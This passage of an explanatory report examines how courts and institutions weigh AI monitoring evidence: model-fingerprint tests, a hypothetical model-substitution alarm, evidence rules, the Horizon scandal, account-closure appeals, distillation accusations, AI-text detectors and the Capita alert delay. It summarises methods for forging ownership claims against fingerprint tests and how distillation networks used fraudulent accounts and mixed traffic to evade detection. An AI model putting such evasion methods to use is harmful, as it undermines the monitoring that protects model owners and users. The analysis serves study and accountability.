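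The researchers tried this method on six ownership tests for image classifiers. False claims succeeded against all six when thresholds were set midway between the scores of unrelated models and those of copies, and against five when stricter thresholds were based only on copies. False claims also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, although the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. The method requires data similar to the suspect model's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

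Honest accusers can get false matches too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on a test for whether a suspect model learned from the owner's data. The test wrongly flagged independent models that had learned from similar data.

A common safeguard requires owners to register their evidence with a trusted timestamp. This stops an accuser from designing triggers around a model that already exists, but the false claims in the study worked even when the triggers were registered before the suspect model existed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge could train several unrelated models and run the accuser's test on them. If the test identifies those as stolen too, the judge should reject the test. The judge could also choose the triggers. Both remedies cost money, and an accuser who could bring many cases might learn to make false claims that the judge's models don't expose.

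Several later methods try to prevent false claims. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIT-Print* that many fingerprint tests are vulnerable because they accept any close resemblance between two models' responses. Their test requires the suspect model's responses to reproduce a signature that the owner registered in advance, which is much harder to achieve with an unrelated model. They report that it stopped every false claim they tried, raised no false alarms on independent models and recognised every reused model. These results come from benchmark models and the attacks the researchers thought to test, so a cleverer accuser might still succeed. The method also needs a trusted verifier to keep the register, and the researchers note that no mature legal provisions exist for one.

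*iSeal* (2025) relies on a secret key that the owner keeps outside the model. Only a model trained with the matching encoder should pass, so an accuser can't present a coincidental resemblance as a fingerprint. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes other methods that report p-values or are designed to resist false claims.

An innocent developer's best defence is probably a record of its own training. Copies of the model saved in the first days of training, with timestamps from before the dispute, could show that it began with random weights. Liu and colleagues discuss a formal version called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves intermediate models and the data used between them so that a judge can repeat the steps. But other researchers have forged records that pass this check for less than the cost of the original training, so a judge would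 also need evidence that the training took place, such as computing bills.

Even proof that one model derives from another doesn't establish theft. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so an accuser would also have to show that whoever built the derived model broke the licence, for instance by failing to credit the original.

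## When courts accept a detector's output

An accuser in court must first persuade a judge to admit the alarm as evidence. The judge may have to decide whether the record is authentic, meaning that it is what the accuser claims, and whether the detector's method is reliable enough for the court to hear. These are separate questions, because even a useless detector can produce an authentic record. Reliable detectors also raise false alarms, so once the alarm is admitted, the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves.

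In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder sells an app that sorts and stores family photographs. The app goes on sale in January 2027, and its model runs on servers owned by a hosting company, Birch. Every night, Alder's detector sends questions to the hosted model and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy. At 03:10 on 3 March, the detector raises an alarm, reporting that Birch is running a different model. That afternoon, the app deletes 4,000 photographs belonging to a customer, Clara.

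Alder accuses Birch of substituting a cheaper model. Birch replies that it only moved the approved model to new chips, and its server log shows the approved model's hash all night. In Alder's tests, the detector missed 10% of substitutions and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, but all the honest hosts in those tests used the old chips. On the new chips, the false-alarm rate turns out to be 15%.

### Authenticity in American courts

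To authenticate its printout under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in American federal courts, Alder needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the printout is the detector's output from 3 March. One way to do this for a computer system, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to explain the process and show that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could describe how the detector collects and compares answers, and present its results from nights when Alder knew which model was running.

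Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace that engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as the alarm. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or a file. If Birch copies its server log onto a drive, a technician can certify that the copy and the original have the same hash. Anyone relying on a certificate must notify the other side and let it inspect the record in time to challenge it.

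Matching hashes show only that the log was copied accurately, not that its entries were true. Even a log with true entries might not resolve the accusation, because the program may have hashed the approved file while the server ran a different one.

The rule against hearsay, which limits the use of statements made outside court, probably doesn't exclude either record. The rule exists mainly because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker, and a program isn't a speaker. But if a Birch engineer typed "moved to new chips, Alder informed" into the log, that note is a person's statement, and Birch would need an exception, most likely the one for routine business records.

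Alder might instead claim that Birch used AI to forge the log. A committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) for such claims, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under this draft, Alder would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the log. Birch would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

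The committee hasn't decided whether courts need this rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The draft also covers only generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to a log that somebody had altered by hand. That is a large gap for tamper alarms, because a person can change a hash in a text file without using AI.

### Reliability and the known error rate

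If Alder calls an expert to explain the alarm, Rule 702 applies. Since December 2023, its text has required the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. At this stage, Alder has to show that its method for detecting a model substitution is sound, but not that Birch made one.

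In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors that judges can use to assess a scientific method. It later allowed judges to apply them to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

| Daubert factor | What a judge might ask about Alder's detector |
|---|---|
| **Testing** | Has anyone tried it on services whose model they knew? |
| **Peer review and publication** | Have outside researchers examined the method? |
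| **Known or potential error rate** | How often does it accuse an honest host with these chips? |
| **Standards for using it** | Did Alder fix the questions and the threshold beforehand? |
| **General acceptance** | Do specialists in model testing consider the method sound? |

The Court didn't set a maximum error rate, and judges can give the factors different weights or use others. An error rate can mislead a judge who asks only for the number. Alder can truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it measured that rate on hosts with the old chips. Rule 702 requires that a method be reliably applied to the case, so Birch has a good argument that Alder tested its detector on the wrong machines.

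The judge might still admit the alarm and leave the dispute about chips to the jury. In *Daubert*, the Court described cross-examination and opposing evidence as the usual ways to attack weak but admissible evidence. In a civil case, Alder wins this point if a substitution is more likely than not. If the jury would put the chance at 5% without the alarm, the alarm raises it to about 83% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only to 24% at a rate of 15%.

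### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702's reliability test applies to expert witnesses. Suppose Alder's office manager, who knows nothing about model testing, runs the detector and brings the printout to court. She gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could satisfy the authenticity requirement for the printout without any witness. The committee proposed Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding the reliability test by offering machine output without an expert.

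The draft rule published for comment in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such evidence had to meet Rule 702's four conditions. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments. By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

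Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad and "simple scientific instruments" too vague, so the committee limited its new draft to AI, dropped the exemption for instruments and set out the four conditions in full. The new draft requires a party to give notice before using such evidence, and it does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, as courts already do with distances from Google Maps.

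The draft also changes how a party proves reliability. Ordinarily the party would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee considered one alternative that always required an expert to establish reliability before trial, and another that also required an expert at trial, which would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702.

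A note attached to the draft lists what judges should examine, and several items would matter to Alder:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit its result;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it;
- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works.

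Alder would do badly on the first of these unless it repeated its tests on the new chips. It would do better on the second if it had saved every question and answer, because Birch's expert could then rerun the comparison. The note advises judges to exclude an AI system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could still overcome that problem by having an expert describe the system's training and present studies showing a low error rate.

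According to the note, evidence that meets the reliability test would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but evidence could satisfy that rule without being reliable enough to admit. Because nobody can cross-examine a program, the note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### The argument over whether courts need it

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked with the committee on the rule, told its May 2026 meeting that the present position was untenable. She used the example of Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from phones. Software can copy a phone's contents, but it can also analyse them to identify, say, the owner's key contacts. A judge can currently admit that conclusion through a witness with no expertise, without applying Rule 702. By the same reasoning, Alder's alarm needs more scrutiny than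 a plain copy of Birch's log, because the alarm is a conclusion.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said at the same meeting that defenders were already seeing AI analysis in their cases without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also reported this problem to the committee, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

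Opponents of the rule for AI evidence offered without an expert disagree about what is wrong with it. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that the published text would probably encourage parties to use unreliable evidence. Other commenters feared that the rule would look like permission to leave the expert out.

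The Justice Department would prefer no rule. It told the committee that trial judges already have enough power to demand an expert, and that the problem hasn't yet arisen in court. It also worried about common technologies that combine AI with other software. In a submission to a January 2026 hearing, one commenter supported a rule but objected to using Rule 702's conditions, because their wording suits human experts better than models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's reporter, the professor who drafts its proposals, answered that many parties would present AI evidence through an expert anyway, who would then have to meet two different standards.

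The redundancy argument is the weakest of these. A judge can demand an expert for Alder's printout, but nothing in the present rules clearly requires it, and Rule 901's standard is much lower than Rule 702's. The fear of encouraging unreliable evidence was a stronger objection to the published text than it is to the new draft, which normally requires an expert. It is harder to judge how often the gap in the present rules matters. Companies like Alder and Birch would probably hire experts under any rule, but a defendant with little money is much less able to expose a bad detector that the prosecution presents without an expert.

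On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to discuss the new draft with technical experts and litigators. That discussion took place in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

The draft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would include Alder's detector. Birch's hash check only compares two strings, but a lawyer could argue that reporting a mismatch is a decision. A narrower definition might exclude simple statistical detectors, whose error rates are just as important.

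*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in early November that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, so even if officials revive the project, Alder's lawyers would have to argue under the existing rules.

### England's presumption that computers work

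English criminal courts once required proof that a computer had worked properly before they admitted a document it produced as evidence of what the document stated. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party relying on a statement in the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault couldn't have affected the document's accuracy.

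Courts accepted fairly thin proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective could give evidence that the shop's tills and central computer were working. She knew the system from her job but didn't understand its technical operation. A witness like her could report an obvious breakdown, but not a hidden fault in the software.

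The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that the section was increasingly hard to comply with as computer systems became more complex. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, effective April 2000. It had already dropped similar conditions for civil cases.

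Courts then relied on an older presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly at the relevant time. They had applied it to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. If the other side produces some evidence of a fault, the party relying on the machine has to prove that it worked. The presumption is reasonable for traffic lights because other drivers will notice if they fail, but much less so when only the owner of a system can see its faults.

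### The Post Office prosecutions

The Post Office used a computer system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. When a branch had less money than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted most of these cases itself. The charges were mainly theft, fraud and false accounting.

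The presumption meant prosecutors didn't have to start by proving that Horizon worked. A subpostmaster who suspected a bug had to produce some evidence of one, but usually had only the unexplained shortfall and her word that she hadn't taken the money. Fujitsu held the error logs and detailed transaction records. Without them, a defendant could hardly say which bug had caused the loss or when.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, disputed Horizon's figures, and her lawyers asked for more information about its faults. A jury convicted her of theft in October 2010, and a judge sent her to prison. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had produced wrong figures at dozens of branches. Their notes recorded a concern that news of it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

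About 550 claimants sued the Post Office together, and the civil case gave their experts access to records that individual defendants had never seen. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He found the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". A later version was better but still had significant bugs, and the version in use during the trial was much more reliable.

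One of those bugs shows why the Law Commission's confidence was mistaken. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Scotland recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to a smaller branch. The screen didn't respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed a false discrepancy of £24,000. Fujitsu traced 112 such events at 88 branches over about five years. Horizon gave no warning that it had counted the same money more than once, and the figures looked like ordinary entries by the user.

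Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the original system, an inserted transaction could look as though somebody had entered it at the branch. An entry under a subpostmaster's name was therefore weaker evidence of what she had done than the courts had believed.

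In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The presumption made the lack of disclosure far more damaging, but it wasn't the only cause of the wrongful convictions, since proper disclosure would have given defendants the evidence to rebut it.

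### Keeping, limiting or replacing the presumption

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked how criminal courts should treat evidence that software generates, which it distinguished from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The presumption remained in force while the ministry considered the replies.

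Courts have a good practical reason to keep some presumption that computers work properly. Most criminal cases now involve digital material, including phone records, bank statements and times on security footage. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer involved had worked, they would spend a lot of money proving facts that nobody seriously doubts, and a guilty defendant could delay a trial by questioning every computer. A phone company's records also have some protection against error, because customers complain when their bills are wrong.

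Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either, because the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and could probably have found somebody to testify that it was operating properly. Bringing the section back would add work to thousands of ordinary cases and might still not expose the next hidden bug.

A better compromise would make the presumption depend on disclosure, as Paul Marshall, a barrister, and colleagues proposed in 2020. The party relying on a computer would first hand over a standard set of documents, including its records of known bugs. It would have to prove the system reliable only if the documents revealed a problem or it couldn't produce them. Lawal and colleagues asked for similar disclosures in their reply to the ministry. Disclosure would take little work for the owner of a well-run system, though the scheme depends on the owner having kept honest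 records.

In an English court, Alder could use the presumption to support its detector, and Birch could use it to support its server log. If the two conflict, the judge can't use the presumption to decide which to believe. Birch's move to new chips might be enough to rebut the presumption for the detector. Alder would need similar evidence against the log, such as an earlier incident in which the hash program had checked the wrong file. Alder could get this through civil disclosure, because the court can order each side to hand over documents that damage its own case.

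Even if the presumption remains in force, it doesn't help Alder much. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises false alarms even when it works properly, so presuming that it worked properly on 3 March doesn't establish that the alarm was true. Alder would need an expert to explain the error rates, and English civil courts allow expert evidence only with the judge's permission. The presumption gives more support to Birch's log, because a hash program that works properly and reads the right file almost never gives the wrong answer.

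### European logging duties

The European Union has no common rule on when civil courts should admit a detector's output, so national courts apply their own procedures. Many let judges weigh evidence freely instead of excluding it beforehand. A German judge would probably appoint an independent expert to examine Alder's detector. The judge would also need to be convinced, without serious doubt, that the substitution happened, so an 83% probability might not be enough for Alder to win, though it would be in America or England.

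The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, helps with authenticity. Under it, courts presume that a qualified electronic time stamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it haven't changed. Only providers that meet the regulation's requirements can issue such stamps. If Birch had its log's latest hash stamped this way every hour, Alder would have to prove that somebody altered the earlier entries after the stamp, though it could still argue that the entries were false from the start.

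Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

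These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The duties wouldn't apply to Alder's app, because sorting family photographs isn't a high-risk use.

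The duties are also of limited help in tamper disputes. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a copy on a separate system, so a company could comply with a log that an administrator can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, which may push companies towards better protection. The six-month retention period is also short. If an investigation begins a year into a slow theft, the company may already have lawfully deleted the first half of the log.

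### Disclosure and presumed defects

Unlike Alder, Clara has neither the detector's results nor the server log. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this problem. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It covers software, including software used over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

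Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person didn't use professionally. Clara could therefore claim the cost of recovering her family photographs, though national law would decide whether she could claim for their sentimental value. Alder couldn't use the directive to recover its lost sales from Birch and would have to rely on their contract.

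Clara still has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But Article 9 lets her ask the court to order Alder to disclose evidence once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A record of the deletion and a statement that she hadn't asked for it might be enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require Alder to present the material in an easily understandable form, which matters if Alder would otherwise hand over a million lines of log entries.

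Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

- Alder fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- Clara shows that the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- Clara shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

She may need only the last of these. An app that deletes 4,000 photographs its user wanted to keep has obviously malfunctioned, whether or not Birch substituted the model. If the court finds the app defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

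Clara would find a less obvious failure harder to prove, such as the app slowly reducing the quality of old photographs over several weeks. Even after disclosure, she might face excessive difficulty in proving what had gone wrong inside the model. If so, the court must presume whatever she shows to be likely, whether that is a defect, a causal link or both. The directive's preamble says that a claimant in this position shouldn't have to explain the particular characteristics of an AI system.

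Alder can rebut every one of these presumptions. It might produce a complete log showing that Clara selected the photographs and confirmed the deletion. Good records therefore put a company in a much better position. But if Alder had deleted its logs under an ordinary retention policy before Clara complained, it might not count as having failed to disclose them, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Clara has three years to bring a claim, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

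Clara might receive the tamper alarm through disclosure. It would damage Alder even if it was false, because it shows that Alder had a warning at 03:10 and left the app running until the afternoon. If the alarm was true, it wouldn't free Alder from liability. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, as when an intruder exploits a weakness in the product. Alder could still try to recover the money from Birch, but it would again have to prove that the alarm was right.

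## Disputes over false accusations and ignored warnings

A user who loses an account because of a false alarm is more likely to fill in an appeal form than to sue. The company that closed the account usually decides the appeal, so the public learns about these disputes mainly from the company's own statistics. Operators also face the opposite complaint, that nobody acted on a true alarm.

### Closed accounts

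Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers built from Claude models to look for breaches of its usage policy, with each classifier designed to detect a particular kind. The company also compares hashes of uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse images. The report's overview gives no error rates for either method.

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it closes and how many closures it reverses. In the table below, the earliest figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the middle row from figures it published in January 2026, and the latest from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

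| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July–December 2024** | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| **July–December 2025** | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| **January–June 2026** | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because the figures don't include how many harmless accounts there were or how many of them Anthropic closed.

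Assuming there were 100 million harmless accounts in the first half of 2026, the false-alarm rate would be 0.042% if the 42,000 reversals were all of Anthropic's mistakes. But there was only about one appeal for every 29 closures. If the closures that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes and the rate would be 1.2%. The true rate is probably between these figures, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the range is too wide to be very useful.

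Fake accounts make the share of closures reversed look reassuringly low, because somebody who loses one will often open another instead of appealing. Anthropic has described one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If, hypothetically, 10 million of the 11.4 million closures were of fake accounts, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining closures, compared with 0.4% of all closures.

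A reversal also doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Anthropic closes accounts for repeated breaches of its usage policy, breaches of its terms, and signing up from an unsupported country. It could correctly close the account of someone who signed up in an unsupported country, then restore it after they moved to a supported one. Reviewers can also mistakenly reject an appeal from someone who did nothing wrong.

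Between the last two periods, account closures rose about eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. The detectors may have become less precise, or the reviewers more lenient. A single faulty rule could also have closed thousands of accounts that Anthropic later restored together.

Figures from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings to users under the heading for suspensions. Dividing successful complaints by "suspensions" would therefore include many people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts two actions if it removes something a user posted and closes the account.

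A company would learn much more by reviewing a random sample of closures, including those nobody appealed. If reviewers found 30 mistakes in 1,000 closures, the 95% interval for the share of mistaken closures would be about 2.1% to 4.3%.

Outside review is less developed for AI services than for social media. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, hears disputes about suspended accounts. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as covered services, but no AI chatbots. A mistaken account closure does less damage if the user can still recover their work. Anthropic lets people on its individual plans export their data after it bans them for breaching the usage policy.

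### Accusations of copying through mass queries

A company can also use its monitoring to accuse a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and said the three had broken its terms of service. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

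| Company accused | Exchanges | Main published grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also cited internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It didn't publish the underlying logs or say how often its method identifies the wrong company. Its post doesn't mention any review of the evidence by a court or an independent body. Fortune reported the claims as allegations of breaking corporate law, though Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

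To support the accusation, Anthropic has to show that the requests came from these companies, that the companies wanted the answers for training, and that they used them. Each claim needs different evidence. Request metadata is mainly relevant to the first. If it identifies particular researchers, it is strong evidence, and a neutral expert could check it without making users' data public.

The number of requests is weaker evidence of their purpose than their content. Running a 10,000-question test 15 times would produce 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But Anthropic also says DeepSeek's prompts repeatedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make useful training data. A researcher studying how models reason might ask the same thing, though probably not through a group of accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated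 timing.

The totals also depend on how well Anthropic separated the suspicious requests from others. Anthropic says one reseller network mixed suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers to avoid detection. Some of the 16 million exchanges could therefore belong to people unconnected to the three companies, although this wouldn't clear the companies of the rest.

Confirmation from other AI companies may not be independent, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of these attacks with them. If a company adds an address supplied by Anthropic to its own detector and later reports suspicious activity from that address, part of its evidence comes from Anthropic.

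An independent body could test the method by giving Anthropic's investigators unlabeled traffic, some from suspected accounts and some from customers with legitimate reasons to send repetitive requests, such as companies that evaluate models. If the investigators attributed several legitimate customers' traffic to a rival laboratory, the accusations would need much more support. Even if they made no mistakes, proving that a rival's model learned from Claude's answers would take further evidence, perhaps from an ownership test.

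### AI-text detectors in student discipline

Courts may not yet have ruled on an alarm from an AI system's own monitor. The closest comparison is with universities that accuse students of cheating because a detector classified their essays as AI-written. Like such a monitor, these detectors give a score that the accused person can't easily check, and the university often decides both the accusation and the appeal.

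In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber, a New York trial judge, annulled such a finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student in a support programme for autistic students. Newby had written a history essay in November 2024 with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detectors, gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied that AI had written the essay, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

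Newsday reports that Adelphi University called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court papers. The university also said the professor had relied on the essay's content and his ten years of grading experience. Turnitin has publicly claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, but Marber's opinion gives no error rate for any of the three detectors.

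Marber annulled the finding mainly because of an email the professor wrote after the university found Newby responsible. In it, the professor said he had expected the university's integrity office to make its own decision, and he encouraged Newby to tell the office again that AI hadn't written the essay. Marber held that the email undermined the accusation so badly that the finding had no valid basis.

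Marber also criticised how the university had handled the case. The university's rules promised Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, but he never got it. The official who decided the case also decided the appeal, and he didn't consider the results from the other two detectors. She ordered the university to remove the violation from Newby's record.

Marber didn't find that Turnitin's score was wrong or decide who had written the essay. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or departed substantially from its own rules. Under that standard, a university that followed its rules could still rely on a detector that was often wrong.

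The two favourable results might not have changed the outcome even if the official had considered them. Suppose each of the three detectors flags 1% of human-written essays and misses half of AI-written ones, and their errors are independent. A flag from one detector multiplies the odds of AI writing by 50, while a favourable result from another only halves them. If an essay had a 10% chance of being AI-written beforehand, the flag would raise this to about 85%, and the two favourable results would lower it to about 59%. The official still had to consider the favourable results, because with different error rates they might have cleared the student.

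Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports decisions by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales. One student admitted using the writing assistant Grammarly but thought the university allowed it. The OIA found that the student hadn't had a fair opportunity to respond, and that the university had relied too heavily on an oral examination. The dispute was partly about whether the student was allowed to use Grammarly, which can't be settled by using a detector to estimate who wrote a sentence.

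In another OIA case, Turnitin had flagged the work of an international student who said they had only looked up synonyms on Google. The OIA criticised the university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for people whose first language isn't English. It didn't find that the detector was less reliable for them, but the university should have asked about the false-alarm rate for such students.

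### What an unread alarm proves

In the opposite kind of dispute, the person harmed wants to show that the alarm was true and the operator ignored it. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at 08:00, an intruder copies a customer's records at noon, and the log shows that nobody opened the alarm until evening. The log proves that the operator had the information four hours before the harm, though not that any employee knew about the intruder. The customer can therefore argue that the operator should have known, which lawyers call constructive notice.

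The law has good reason to recognise constructive notice. If only alarms that somebody had read could count against an operator, the operator would be safer leaving them unread. Duties to report incidents can create the same problem. California's SB 53 generally gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer could delay discovery, and therefore the deadline, by never opening its alarms.

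To hold the operator liable, the customer usually has to show, in addition to constructive notice, that a reasonable operator would have acted in time and that acting would have prevented the harm. Hindsight makes acting in time look easier than it was, because the court already knows which alarm mattered. At 08:00 that alarm may have been among 4,000 others, nearly all of them false. To judge the operator fairly, the court needs to see the whole queue as it looked that morning.

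### The Capita breach

Capita, a British outsourcing company, used this argument after hackers stole data on about 6.6 million people in March 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, examined the company's response in detail in its *Penalty Notice* (2025).

On 22 March a Capita employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes, Capita's security software raised an alert of the second-highest priority, which included the laptop's address and referred to attempts to steal passwords and gain extra privileges. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to cut the laptop off from the network. The intruder needed a little over four hours to take control of an administrator's account. Between 29 and 30 March the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, and on 31 March used ransomware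 to attack Capita's systems.

Capita said its security team had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. The ICO accepted that numbers had risen. In the first three weeks of March, the daily total was 22.2% above the average since September, and alerts of this priority were at double their average. But the company's records showed that it had been slow to respond to alerts for months.

| Month | High-priority alerts handled within Capita's one-hour target |
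|---|---|
| **November 2022** | 26.4% |
| **December 2022** | 23.1% |
| **January 2023** | 19.3% |
| **February 2023** | 28.6% |
| **March 2023** | 24.8% |

Capita did worse in December and January, when it had significantly fewer alerts, than in March. The team also had no alerts of the highest priority to handle when this one arrived, so the increase in March can't explain much of the delay. The team may still have had more work than it could handle all along. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it often had only one analyst on a shift.

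Capita also objected that the one-hour target was its own ambition and not a legal duty. The ICO answered that it could consider internal targets when judging whether security was adequate, and compared Capita's with those of 16 other security services. Their targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. The comparison mattered because judging companies only by their own targets would leave a careful company worse off than one that set none.

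The company did not completely ignore the alert. It said its software had automatically stopped the malicious program, although the ICO found its accounts of this contradictory. In any case, the program had already downloaded other tools that gave the intruder a way in. The security team couldn't disconnect the laptop automatically, so a person had to do it.

The ICO concluded that the delay more likely than not led to the theft. It first proposed fines totalling £45 million, but agreed a settlement of £14 million after considering Capita's arguments and the company's improvements (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). Capita admitted the breaches of data protection law and agreed not to appeal. The fine also covered other failures, including weak controls on administrators' accounts, which testers had flagged at least three times, so we can't tell how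 much of it was for the late response. Because of the settlement, no court tested the ICO's reasoning about alarms.

### When an operator can say it had too many alarms

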